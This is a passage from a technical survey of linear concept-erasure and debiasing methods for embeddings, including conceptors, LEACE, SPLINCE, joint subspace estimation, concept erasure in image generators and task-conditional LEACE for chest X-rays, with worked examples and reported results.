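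The method extends to three concepts. Each pass rotates v₂ away from v₁, then rotates v₃ away from its projection onto the plane of v₁ and v₂. Aboagye and colleagues tried this with gendered terms, pleasant and unpleasant words, and first names common in the United States and Mexico. The WEAT score for the strongest association, between names and pleasantness, fell from 1.15 to 0.14 in five passes. The other two WEAT scores fell below 0.01, and all three SWEAT scores stayed within 0.02 of their starting values. These scores come from the words used for fitting, so the earlier caution applies.

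Once the concepts are perpendicular, rotating the whole space can give each one its own coordinate without changing any distance or angle. A program that ranks job applications could then ignore the gender coordinate, while one that works out whom "she" refers to could use it. But the method needs two opposite word lists for each concept. Aboagye and colleagues note that nobody has found suitable lists for non-binary gender, and occupations have no obvious opposite poles either.

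### Deleting the subspace and adding back a neutral average

Another way to soften a deletion is to put something harmless in the gap. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, apply this to vision-language models such as CLIP, which place images and captions in the same space. Their method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), finds directions with INLP and deletes them. It then adds back the deleted part of a neutral average m:

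x′ = Px + (I − P)m

The vector m is the mean embedding of the images for which a second classifier is least confident in predicting the attribute. Suppose P deletes the horizontal direction and m is (4,5). Then (3,2) and (7,2) both move to (4,2), whereas projection alone would move both to (0,2).

The added term is the same for every image, so a probe cannot use it to tell images apart. But it changes the angles between image and caption embeddings, and this can affect accuracy because CLIP labels an image with the caption whose embedding makes the smallest angle with the image's. If the only aim were to move the vectors as little as possible, the best choice for m would be the overall mean.

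Zhao and colleagues developed SPD after testing an earlier method, SFID. SFID replaces the 100 most predictive coordinates out of CLIP's 512 with neutral values. They trained new linear probes on edited embeddings of FairFace, a set of face photographs. The table shows each probe's accuracy as a percentage.

| Attribute | No edit | SFID | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions | Uniform guessing |
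|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 11.1 |

Replacing a fifth of the coordinates did almost nothing, while deleting five well-chosen directions removed much of the attribute. The baseline in the last column may be too low, since always guessing the largest age group would beat 11.1% if the groups are unequal. Deleting ten directions instead of five could also remove information about other attributes. Deleting ten race directions lowered a probe's accuracy at gender to 68.3%, and deleting ten age directions lowered accuracy at race to 30.8%. Deleting ten gender directions barely affected accuracy at race or age.

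The practical gains over SFID are much smaller than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues deleted five directions and had three models sort photographs into 52 occupations. With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the average gap between demographic groups fell from 11.6 to 9.9, compared with 10.2 for SFID. The standard deviations are about 0.8, so the two methods are indistinguishable on this test. The paper defines the gap by how often each group receives each label, but with 52 labels that average could not exceed 3.8 percentage points, so the reported figures probably measure something else, such as accuracy within each occupation. SFID narrowed the gap about as much even though it left gender almost perfectly readable, which is further evidence that what a probe can read differs from what a classifier uses.

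Compared with projection alone, adding back the neutral average raised accuracy by 1.3, 0.3 and 0.6 points in the three models and changed the gap by at most 0.06. The 0.3-point gain is smaller than its standard deviation.

In image generation, SPD corrected gender errors better than it corrected stereotypes. When a prompt specified a man or a woman, Stable Diffusion XL produced the wrong gender in 2.4% of images before the edit and 0.8% after it. For neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a [profession]", the more common gender in each set of ten images made up 83% of the set on average before the edit and 79% after it. Choosing the gender at random would give about 62%.

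### Shrinking directions with conceptors

A projection multiplies some directions by zero and leaves the rest alone. A conceptor, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014, leads to a softer filter that multiplies each direction by its own factor between 0 and 1. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) applied it to word vectors. Let R be the covariance matrix of the vectors for a list of attribute words. The conceptor is

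C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where a is a setting called the aperture. C reproduces the listed vectors as well as it can, subject to a penalty on large entries. To reduce bias, one applies the complement, I − C. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the complement multiplies a vector by

1/(1 + a²λ)

If a is 1 and the variances are 9 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, the factors are 0.1 and 0.8, and (3, 2) becomes (0.3, 1.6). A larger aperture shrinks both coordinates more.

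The filter shrinks the directions in which the listed words vary, whether or not men and women differ along them. For example, one such list includes both "daughter" and "cowgirls", which differ a great deal but not in gender. The filter is therefore less targeted than a difference in means.

*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) applied the filter to BERT's last layer. SEAT's average effect size fell from 0.620 to 0.311, and the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 77.7 to 79.5. INLP reduced the effect size further, to 0.204, but lowered the GLUE score to 76.8. The 0.311 is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the word list and text collection that gave the best SEAT scores. Most settings with the same text collection gave 0.35 to 0.40.

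The filter had mixed results on WinoBias, which measures how well a model works out which person "he" or "she" refers to. It reduced the performance gap between male and female pronouns from 38.3 to 22.3, but the gap between sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that break them rose from 11.2 to 27.0. Yifei and colleagues attribute this to a known trade-off between the two measures.

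Conceptors can also be combined using matrix versions of AND, OR and NOT. Yifei and colleagues combined a gender filter and a race filter, and tested associations with combinations such as African American women. The combined filter reduced the effect size from 0.673 to 0.434, compared with 0.613 for the gender filter alone and 0.635 for the race filter alone. But it barely reduced the effect size for gender by itself, from 0.620 to 0.591.

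The filter's name can mislead once other operations surround it. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, analysed a version that people use to steer language models away from traits such as sycophancy:

x′ = m + β(I − C)(x − m)

Here m is the average vector when the trait is present, and the gain β rescales the result. With β = 2, a direction shrinks only if the filter's own factor is below one half. At the aperture of 0.05 that earlier work used, the smallest overall factor in any of 21 fitted filters (three models and seven traits) was 1.66, so every direction grew.

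Razdan and Balamurugan then compared 480 pairs of responses generated with and without C, keeping m and β the same, across four traits and three models. Removing C changed the wording of 285 responses, but the average trait scores differed by at most 5.25 points out of 100, and all twelve confidence intervals for the differences included zero. So there is no good evidence that the fitted matrix helped suppress the traits at this setting. They did not generate text at larger apertures, where the matrix has a much larger effect.

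### Invertible edits keep the information

The conceptor filter never multiplies a direction by exactly zero, so anyone can undo it. If x′ = Ax and A has an inverse, then any linear score of the original vector is also a linear score of the edited one:

w·x = (A⁻ᵀw)·x′

In the example with factors 0.1 and 0.8, a classifier that gave the horizontal coordinate a weight of 1 needs a weight of 10 after the edit to make the same predictions. More generally, linear guardedness requires AΣxz = 0, which an invertible A can satisfy only if Σxz was already zero. An invertible linear edit therefore cannot hide an attribute from a linear classifier that is refitted after the edit.

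Razdan and Balamurugan trained new probes on edited vectors to see whether a trait was still readable. They used separate data to fit the edit, train the probe and test it. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, was 0.893 both before and after the conceptor filter. It fell to 0.663 after LEACE and to 0.669 after INLP deleted 20 directions. Deleting 20 random directions left it at 0.891. Accuracy after LEACE stayed above 0.5, the chance level, which is unsurprising with 120 fitting examples in spaces of 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions.

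The conceptor result illustrates the theorem but is a weak test of it because the edit was so small. At an aperture of 0.05 and a gain of 1, the squared size of the edit was 0.09% of the data's variance, and a probe would have worked even without the edit. A stronger filter could make a probe fail in practice. At an aperture of 2, the smallest scaling factor was 0.003, so a classifier would need a weight about 330 times as large to compensate. Training that penalises large weights would discourage this, and rounding or noise added after the edit could obscure the remaining signal.

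OSCaR's rotation is also invertible. It preserves each vector's length and the order of the angles, so anyone who knows v₁ and v₂ can calculate the original vector. But the graded rotation is not a linear map, so a refitted linear classifier cannot always recover its old predictions. It can if it uses only the plane of v₁ and v₂ and its boundary passes through the origin, because the rotation sends every line through the origin to another line through the origin. In other cases, undoing the edit requires a nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network.

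Repeated OSCaR lowered the SWEAT score for gender from 1.77 to 0.64, almost as far as INLP did, even though INLP deleted the directions it found and OSCaR only rearranged vectors in a reversible way. SWEAT and WEAT compare angles, so a lower score does not show whether information was removed or just moved.

Adding a constant after deletion doesn't change any covariance, so if P deletes the differences between the group means, no linear classifier can recover the attribute, whatever the constant is. SPD doesn't meet this condition because it stops after a fixed number of INLP directions, which is why its gender probe was still 67.7% accurate.

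The better edit depends on who will use the vectors. A rotation can weaken the existing association for a search engine that ranks words by angle, or for a classifier that nobody will retrain, while leaving "matriarch" female. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who can train a new classifier on the rotated vectors and look for gender wherever the rotation put it.

A language model that keeps training can also adapt to the correction. Yifei and colleagues inserted a conceptor filter after every layer of BERT and continued training. The SEAT bias score fell to 0.280 early on, then fluctuated and rose again. When they loaded the trained weights into a BERT without the filters, the score was 0.592, close to the original 0.620, so nearly all of the reduction came from the filters. Yifei and colleagues suggest that the model may have relearned the bias. If so, the experiment does not show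 whether it relearned the bias from the training text or by compensating for filters that had left the information in place.

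## Protecting a task or other concepts during removal

An edit can permanently delete an attribute, which OSCaR's rotation does not do, and still protect something chosen in advance. Linear guardedness requires only that P map Σxz to zero, which leaves the range of P free. LEACE chooses the range that moves the vectors as little as possible. Anyone with task labels can instead choose the range to protect the task.

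### Keeping the task covariance

SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues published in 2025 (their preprint called it SPLICE), is the smallest edit that meets two conditions:

PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

The first condition prevents linear predictors from recovering the attribute. The second keeps Σxy, the covariance between the representation x and the task label y, unchanged. The covariance of any linear score w·x with y is w·Σxy, so the second condition preserves it for every linear score. If y has only two values, the average vector of each task class also stays the same.

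The formula follows from the same regression argument as LEACE's. Write g for Σxz and h for Σxy, and suppose that each is a single vector. LEACE computes an attribute score, gᵀΣxx⁻¹x, and subtracts a multiple of it along g. That score may be correlated with the task, in which case subtracting it changes the task covariance. SPLINCE therefore regresses the attribute score on the matching task score, hᵀΣxx⁻¹x, and uses only the remainder. The weights of the remainder are

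t = Σxx⁻¹(g − ch), where c = (gᵀΣxx⁻¹h) / (hᵀΣxx⁻¹h)

and the edit is

r(x) = x − g · (t·(x − μ)) / (t·g)

Since t·h = 0, the subtracted amount is uncorrelated with y. The edit still moves vectors only along g, so it is the same kind of subspace correction as LEACE, but with a different projection angle.

In the earlier example of the leaning cloud, Σxx has rows (2,1) and (1,1), and Σxz lies along (1,0). If Σxy is (1,2), then Σxx⁻¹g = (1,−1), Σxx⁻¹h = (−1,3) and c = −1/5, so t = (0.8,−0.4). SPLINCE divides t by t·g = 0.8 to get (1,−0.5), and therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the horizontal coordinate.

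| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Σxy = (1,2) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | (0,2) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | (2,2) | 1 |
| SPLINCE | (x₂/2, x₂) | (1,2) | 1.25 |

All three edits hide the attribute from linear classifiers. The orthogonal projection reduces the horizontal coordinate's covariance with the task to 0, LEACE doubles it, and SPLINCE keeps it at 1 but moves the representations a quarter more than LEACE does.

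Preserving only the length of Σxy is a weaker requirement, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out. An edit that sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂/2, x₂) changes a Σxy of (1, 2) to (−1, 2), which has the same length. But a high horizontal coordinate now indicates a low y instead of a high one, so an existing classifier that relied on that coordinate would use it in the wrong direction.

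### When the task and the attribute overlap

SPLINCE has no solution if Σxy is a multiple of Σxz, because P would have to delete and preserve the same direction. With several attributes or task labels, the column spaces of Σxy and Σxz must not share any direction.

SPLINCE can still be applied when the attribute and the task nearly overlap, but it then changes the representations much more than LEACE does. Let r be the correlation between the best linear prediction of the attribute and the best linear prediction of the task. The formula implies that SPLINCE's mean squared change is LEACE's divided by 1 − r². In the example, r² is 0.2, so the change is 1.25 for SPLINCE and 1 for LEACE. With r = 0.9 SPLINCE's change is 5.3 times LEACE's, and with r = 0.99 it is 50 times.

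Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove a related limit that doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. If two directions have a cosine of ρ, any matrix that deletes one and preserves the other must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

This stretch factor is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. A matrix that stretches some vectors that much also magnifies any noise along them. No such matrix exists at a cosine of 1 or −1.

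They also built the impossible case in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, with features A and B pointing in exactly opposite directions. In 30 of these networks, LEACE lowered the AUROC of the output for B from 0.853 to 0.502, but it more than doubled the squared error for A, from 0.020 to 0.044. Training only the output layer to suppress B lowered the AUROC about as much, to 0.504, without affecting A. However, this only hid B, since resetting a single number in the output layer, the bias of B's output, brought the AUROC back to 0.820.

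### Who benefits from the choice of range

The second theorem in the SPLINCE paper shows that a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after all three edits, because they have the same kernel. This limits how much protecting a task or other concepts can help.

With a penalty on the classifier's weights, SPLINCE falls between the other two methods. To output x₂, a classifier needs weights whose squares sum to at least 0.8 after SPLINCE, compared with 1 after the orthogonal projection and 0.5 after LEACE. LEACE makes the task easiest here, even though it ignores the task, because of the sign of the correlation. In the four-point dataset, a task label with Σxy = (1,2) is y = 2x₂ − z, which falls as z rises, and deleting z strengthens the horizontal coordinate's link with the task.

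Suppose instead that y = 2x₂ + z. Now Σxy is (3,2). LEACE reduces it to (2,2), while SPLINCE preserves it by sending (x₁, x₂) to (1.5x₂, x₂). The required sum of squares is 0.31 after SPLINCE and still 0.5 after LEACE. SPLINCE suits cases like this, where removing the attribute would also remove part of the task signal. But it can't recover the part of y that came from z, so it makes up the missing covariance by scaling up the height in the first coordinate.

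The range also matters when the model is frozen, so its later weights won't change. SPLINCE preserves each task class's average score under the old classifier, which is useful when the classifier has a fixed cutoff. But LEACE can give a smaller mean squared error. For y = 2x₂ − z, the score 3x₂ − x₁ predicts y perfectly before any edit. Afterwards its mean squared error is 1 with LEACE, 1.25 with SPLINCE and 2 with the orthogonal projection. Among affine edits that guard the attribute, LEACE always gives the lowest mean squared error for a task score fitted by least squares before the edit, because it minimises the mean squared change in every linear score.

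Holstege and colleagues found that SPLINCE damaged the main task less than the alternatives did on both Bias in Bios and WinoBias, the pronoun test. Their second theorem implies that any advantage for a linear classifier refitted on edited biographies must come from the penalty or from stopping training early, so it could shrink or vanish under different training settings. The case for SPLINCE is stronger in a language model, because the later layers normally stay frozen and receive the edited vectors directly.

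### Learning the attribute and task subspaces together

SPLINCE removes all of Σxz, which may be the wrong goal if the attribute and the task are correlated only by accident in the training data. For example, if most of the waterbirds in a training set appear on water, the average vectors for "water background" and "land background" differ partly because the birds differ, so removing that difference also removes some information about the bird.

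Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, an earlier paper from part of the SPLINCE team, try to separate the two. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) assumes that the attribute and the task occupy perpendicular subspaces, and it estimates both:

1. Fit two logistic regressions at once, one for the attribute and one for the task, keeping their weight vectors perpendicular and minimising the sum of their losses.
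2. Delete the task direction and repeat step 1 until no task directions remain. The attribute direction found at that point is perpendicular to all the task directions.
3. Put the task directions back, delete the attribute direction, and start again to look for another one.

A direction counts as an attribute direction only if it passes two statistical tests. It must predict the attribute better than always guessing the most common value would, and better than it predicts the task. INLP applies only the first test, so it keeps deleting task directions as long as they help predict the attribute.

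JSE gives up linear guardedness. In the JSE paper's artificial data, the attribute depends only on the first coordinate and the task only on the second, but the two coordinates have a correlation of, say, 0.8. JSE aims to delete the first coordinate and keep the second. Because of the correlation, a classifier can still predict the attribute from the second coordinate. This is a failure if the aim is to hide the attribute, but it is harmless if the aim is to stop a classifier from using a shortcut, since the classifier can now use only the task feature.

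On the same data, LEACE must delete the direction (1, 0.8), because the group means differ along it. This leaves only x₂ − 0.8x₁ of the two coordinates, and a classifier trained on this combination gives an input a lower score if it has the attribute. On test data without the correlation, accuracy after LEACE was 92% for inputs with the task label but not the attribute, and only 56% for inputs with both. After JSE, it was about 83% in every group. Choosing another range with SPLINCE would not help a classifier refitted without a penalty, because the uneven accuracy comes from the kernel.

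The team also tested three real datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the attribute is the background. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair, and the attribute is sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether two sentences contradict each other, and the attribute is whether the second sentence ends in "!!", which the team added to some examples. The attribute matched the task label in 90% of the training data and 50% of the test data. The table gives the lowest accuracy, as a percentage, among the four combinations of task label and attribute.

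| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| RLACE | 57.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| JSE | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

On Waterbirds, LEACE and RLACE performed worse than no edit. The accuracies by group fit the explanation from the artificial data. After LEACE, accuracy for one type of bird was 61.1% on its usual background and 91.1% on the unusual one, whereas without an edit the unusual background was harder. So LEACE removed the original shortcut, but the refitted classifier overcorrected. When bird and background were uncorrelated in the training data, all these methods scored between 87.3% and 87.6%.

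The exception is MultiNLI, where LEACE beat JSE by 4 points. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT made the two concepts overlap in its vectors, so no pair of perpendicular subspaces could separate them. In their test on artificial data with the true directions 75° apart instead of 90°, JSE removed a little of the task information and left a little of the attribute, but it still did better than the other methods.

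With few examples and a strong correlation, JSE has trouble identifying which direction belongs to which label. INLP, by contrast, gets worse as the sample grows, because more data make it easier to detect that a task feature also predicts the attribute.

### Sparing related concepts in image generators

The same problem arises in image generators, where there is no task label. The owner of a model such as Stable Diffusion may want it to stop drawing Snoopy but keep drawing Mickey Mouse. Each word in a prompt becomes a vector, and cross-attention layers turn it into a "value" vector that influences what appears in the image. An earlier method, AdaVD, records Snoopy's value vector t and removes that direction from the prompt's value vectors. But t also contains whatever Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters.

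Several methods from 2026 therefore strip the shared part out of t before deleting anything. Let the columns of R be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the concepts to keep. The part of the target that lies outside their subspace is

t⊥ = t − RRᵀt

and the edit deletes only that part:

x′ = x − (t⊥·x)/(t⊥·t⊥) · t⊥

A vector built from the retained concepts has no component along t⊥, so it doesn't change. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) does the same for several target directions, subtracting the retained part from each and then projecting out what is left.

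Protecting other concepts leaves part of the target in place, and the more the target resembles those concepts, the more of it remains. For example, if the kept concepts span the horizontal axis and the target is t = (3,2), the part of t orthogonal to them is t⊥ = (0,2). Removing that part turns the target into (3,0), which leaves 69% of its squared length.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, soften the subtraction. Their method, CARE, stacks the vectors of M retained concepts as the rows of a matrix B and deletes the direction

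d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

Each component of t shrinks according to how strongly the retained concepts use that direction. In the same example, suppose the retained concepts have a mean square of 4 horizontally and 0 vertically, and γ is 0.5. The formula then divides the horizontal part by 4.5 and the vertical part by 0.5, giving d = (0.67, 4). Apart from scale, this applies the conceptor complement from the previous section, fitted to the retained concepts, to the target's direction. The method reduces to AdaVD when γ is very large and to the hard projection above when γ is near zero. Both methods also use a gate, which applies the edit mainly to vectors that resemble t.

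The team measured erasure by CLIP score, which is CLIP's estimate of how well an image matches its concept, and damage by FID, which compares the images generated before and after the edit. Lower is better for both. Erasing Snoopy lowered his CLIP score from 28.5 to 19.4 with CARE and to 20.3 with AdaVD. The FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.4 with CARE and 5.7 with AdaVD, and CARE was also better on the other four concepts tested.

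In a fuller table in the appendix, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell from 27.3 to 22.7 after CARE erased Snoopy, although SpongeBob was supposed to be preserved. With AdaVD, the score stayed at 27.3. Upman and colleagues treat these scores as secondary, but a drop of that size suggests damage that the FID did not reflect. The pattern is erratic, however, since SpongeBob's score was 27.2 when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together.

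Erasing both characters also shows the cost of protecting shared structure. Mickey's score fell only to 22.6 with CARE, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. For the actor Bruce Lee, the result depended sharply on γ:

| Setting | CLIP score for Bruce Lee | FID for Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| CARE, γ = 1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |
| CARE, γ = 0.2 | 17.2 | 6.5 |
| CARE, γ = 0.1 | 30.0 | 4.4 |

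At γ = 0.1, the edit protected so much of what faces have in common that it barely removed Bruce Lee, whose score without any edit was about 31. Retaining concepts closely related to him also weakened the removal, giving a score of 22.9 instead of 17.2 at γ = 0.2.

Double Projections replaces the target instead of simply deleting part of it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, first project the target onto a set of "safe" concepts to get a substitute t*. They then change the weights of a layer so that it treats the target as t*, under the constraint that its output for every retained concept stays the same. The change has the same effect as editing the layer's input as follows:

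x′ = x − (t⊥·x)/(t⊥·t⊥) · (t − t*)

The edit maps t to t* and leaves the retained concepts unchanged. If the safe concepts span the same subspace as the retained ones, then t − t* equals t⊥ and the edit is the same as the hard projection. Setting t* to zero would remove the target completely and still keep the retained concepts, as SPLINCE does with a task. But in the small example, this would map (0,1) to (−1.5,0), turning a vector orthogonal to the retained concepts into one that lies entirely in their span. Using a substitute avoids some of that distortion, and it suits a generator, which has to draw something when given the prompt.

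Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used an image classifier to identify the objects in the generated images. The table compares their method with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which minimises a sum of erasure and preservation errors and so can accept more of one error to reduce the other. They also ran both methods on FLUX, a newer image generator. All figures are averages over the ten objects.

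| Model and method | Target recognised before (%) | Target recognised after (%) | Drop for the other nine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, UCE | 85.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion, Double Projections | 85.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| FLUX, UCE | 90.6 | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| FLUX, Double Projections | 90.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The classifier evidently could not recognise the object from the part of the target that survived, but preventing the classifier from recognising the object is easier than hiding it from a probe.

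The theorem implies no drop for retained concepts, but there is one because the constraint covers each concept's own vector, while the edited layer receives that vector with information about the word's position added. The text encoder's attention layers also mix in information from other words in the prompt. In FLUX, the team instead edited the embedding layers, before position information is added, and they credit this choice for the cleaner result.

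## When the attribute and the task are correlated

In the New Zealand chest X-rays, 39% of the images with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) also show a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others. A hospital that shares embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax will therefore reveal something about past treatment, however it edits the embeddings. Anyone who uses them to find the images with a pneumothorax also learns which images are much more likely to show a tube.

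He and colleagues argue that an edit should remove only the information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't already provide. LEACE instead gives patients with and without a tube the same average embedding. When tubes and diagnoses are correlated, no edit can do both and keep a linear signal for the diagnosis.

### What the label reveals by itself

Imputation means guessing the attribute from the task label alone. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call the resulting disclosure fundamental leakage. They accept it because people who use a service must at least reveal the answer they asked for, but warn that it can still allow harmful inferences. They also prove that if the input never determines the label with certainty, any representation useful for the task reveals more about some other attribute than the label does. The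 narrower aim of He and colleagues is to protect one named attribute.

Imputation is easy to measure. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The difference, written β, is 0.77. Ranking images by diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of

1/2 + |β|/2

which is the 0.886 reported earlier. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling.

Conditional leakage is what the representation reveals about the attribute among inputs that share the same task label. It is measured by giving the attacker the diagnosis as well as the embedding, then computing the AUROC only over pairs of images with the same diagnosis, one with a tube and one without. The diagnosis doesn't help distinguish the images in such a pair, so an attacker that uses only the diagnosis scores 0.5.

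An attack that beats the ceiling proves that an embedding has conditional leakage, because no attack could beat it otherwise. An attack that stays below the ceiling doesn't prove that there is no leakage. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained a network to send image features that show whether a person is smiling but hide the person's sex. An attacker with the features guessed sex with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% that the true smiling label alone allows, so they concluded that the features reveal no more than the task prediction. But another attacker, who saw only the network's smiling predictions, was 57.4% accurate. Anyone with the features could train a classifier to make much the same predictions, so the first attacker was evidently not the strongest possible.

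### Why one edit cannot meet both targets

Suppose a hospital has ten patients. Four have both a tube and a pneumothorax, four have neither, one has only a tube, and one has only a pneumothorax. The coordinate x₁ is 1 for patients with a tube, and x₂ is 1 for patients with a pneumothorax.

The average vector is (1, 0.8) for patients with a tube and (0, 0.2) for the rest. LEACE has to delete the difference, (1, 0.6), which leaves only the combination x₂ − 0.6x₁. The last column of the table shows an edit, described below, that works within each diagnosis.

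| Patients | Number | Original vector | x₂ − 0.6x₁, left by LEACE | After the conditional edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube and pneumothorax | 4 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | (0.8, 1) |
| Pneumothorax only | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.8, 1) |
| Tube only | 1 | (1, 0) | −0.6 | (0.2, 0) |
| Neither | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.2, 0) |

After LEACE, the average value is 0.2 both with and without a tube, as linear guardedness requires. But among patients with a pneumothorax, those with a tube are at 0.4 and the one without is at 1, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can identify the tubes perfectly. Ranking all ten patients by this value predicts tubes with an AUROC of only 0.64, which is below the ceiling of 0.8 in this example, so comparing the AUROC with the ceiling would not reveal the problem.

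The general proof uses the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into a part within groups and a part between them. Let q be the share of inputs with y = 1. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares that have the attribute among inputs with y = 1 and y = 0, let m₁ and m₀ be the mean representations of those two sets, and let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances of x with z inside them. Then

Σxz = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

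In the example, the terms within the labels add up to (0.16, 0) and the last term is (0.09, 0.15). Their sum, (0.25, 0.15), is parallel to (1, 0.6), the direction LEACE deletes.

If the edited vectors have the same mean for each value of the attribute, then Σxz = 0. If these means are also equal within each label, then c₀ = c₁ = 0. When both hold, the last term of the formula must also be zero. Either ρ₁ = ρ₀, so the label and the attribute are unrelated, or m₁ = m₀, so no linear predictor can do better at the task than a constant guess.

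The proof applies to every edit, so choosing a better range cannot avoid the conflict. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task, so it necessarily leaves some covariance with the attribute within at least one label. Even when the label and attribute are unrelated, LEACE can leave conditional leakage, because it deletes only one direction and c₀ and c₁ may point in two different directions.

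The table also shows how LEACE can make the task harder. On the pneumothorax coordinate, the distance between a patient with both conditions and a patient with neither falls from 1 to 0.4, while the distance between the two patients with one condition each rises from 1 to 1.6. In general, if the task classes are equally well separated in both attribute groups, the first distance is multiplied by 1 − β and the second by 1 + β. Pairs of the first type follow the correlation and are always more numerous (here 16 to 1), so in noisy data the decrease usually matters more.

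### Why full independence does not help

Linear guardedness only equalises means, but a stronger, nonlinear eraser would not avoid the conflict either. The strongest possible target is full statistical independence, where x has the same distribution whether or not the attribute is present. If x is independent of z but still tells us something about y, it must have conditional leakage. Without leakage, the distribution of x would depend only on the label. Because the two attribute groups contain the labels in different proportions, x would then be distributed differently in each group, which contradicts independence.

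A representation can be independent of an attribute and still reveal it to anyone who knows the label, even when the label and attribute are unrelated. Suppose the label y and the attribute z are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and the representation is x = y XOR z, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Given x alone, z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But x and y together determine z exactly. For example, if both are 1, z must be 0. An audit of x alone would therefore find perfect erasure and miss this leakage.

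### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues therefore require the covariance between x and z to be zero within each label. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), makes the smallest affine edit that achieves this. After whitening the whole dataset, it deletes the directions of c₀ and c₁, whereas LEACE deletes the direction of Σxz. When the label and attribute each have two values, TC-LEACE deletes at most two directions.

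The algebra is the same as for LEACE applied to two attributes at once, one for each label. For inputs with a given label, that label's attribute is z minus the average of z among those inputs, and for all other inputs it is zero.

In the ten-patient example, c₀ and c₁ both lie along x₁, so the edit changes only that coordinate. It replaces x₁ with 0.8 for every patient with a pneumothorax and 0.2 for everyone else, which is how common tubes are given each diagnosis. Patients with the same diagnosis become identical. The average vectors of patients with and without a tube still differ, because the edit keeps the association that the label carries. The covariance that remains is

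Σxz = (ρ₁ − ρ₀)Σxy

and this is exactly what one would expect from a representation with no conditional leakage.

The within-profession variant of INLP had a similar aim but deleted hundreds of directions. Eid and colleagues fit a separate LEACE projection for each task label, so their receiver has to predict the label to choose which projection to apply. TC-LEACE is a single map. The hospital needs both the attribute and task labels to fit it, but can then apply it to new embeddings without either.

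### The chest X-ray test

As with CelebA, He and colleagues used separate groups of people to fit the edit, train the attackers and run the final test. The main experiment used embeddings from RAD-DINO. The table gives AUROCs, and the "best attacker" is again the better of logistic regression and a small neural network.

| Measure | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
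| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube overall, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the overall attack reached 0.804, which is below the ceiling of 0.886. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as it must. The embeddings therefore pass both common audits, yet an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. The overall attack also makes TC-LEACE look leakier than LEACE, although the two leak almost equally within each diagnosis.

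TC-LEACE reduced the loss for the linear pneumothorax classifier from 0.176 to 0.042. The losses from LEACE were mainly on treated patients, as the theory predicts. Without an edit, the classifier distinguished treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.949, and untreated ones with an AUROC of 0.886. LEACE lowered these to 0.614 and 0.808. The original advantage for treated cases was probably partly a shortcut, because a classifier can detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on untreated cases (0.854), so keeping the shortcut does not explain all of its gain.

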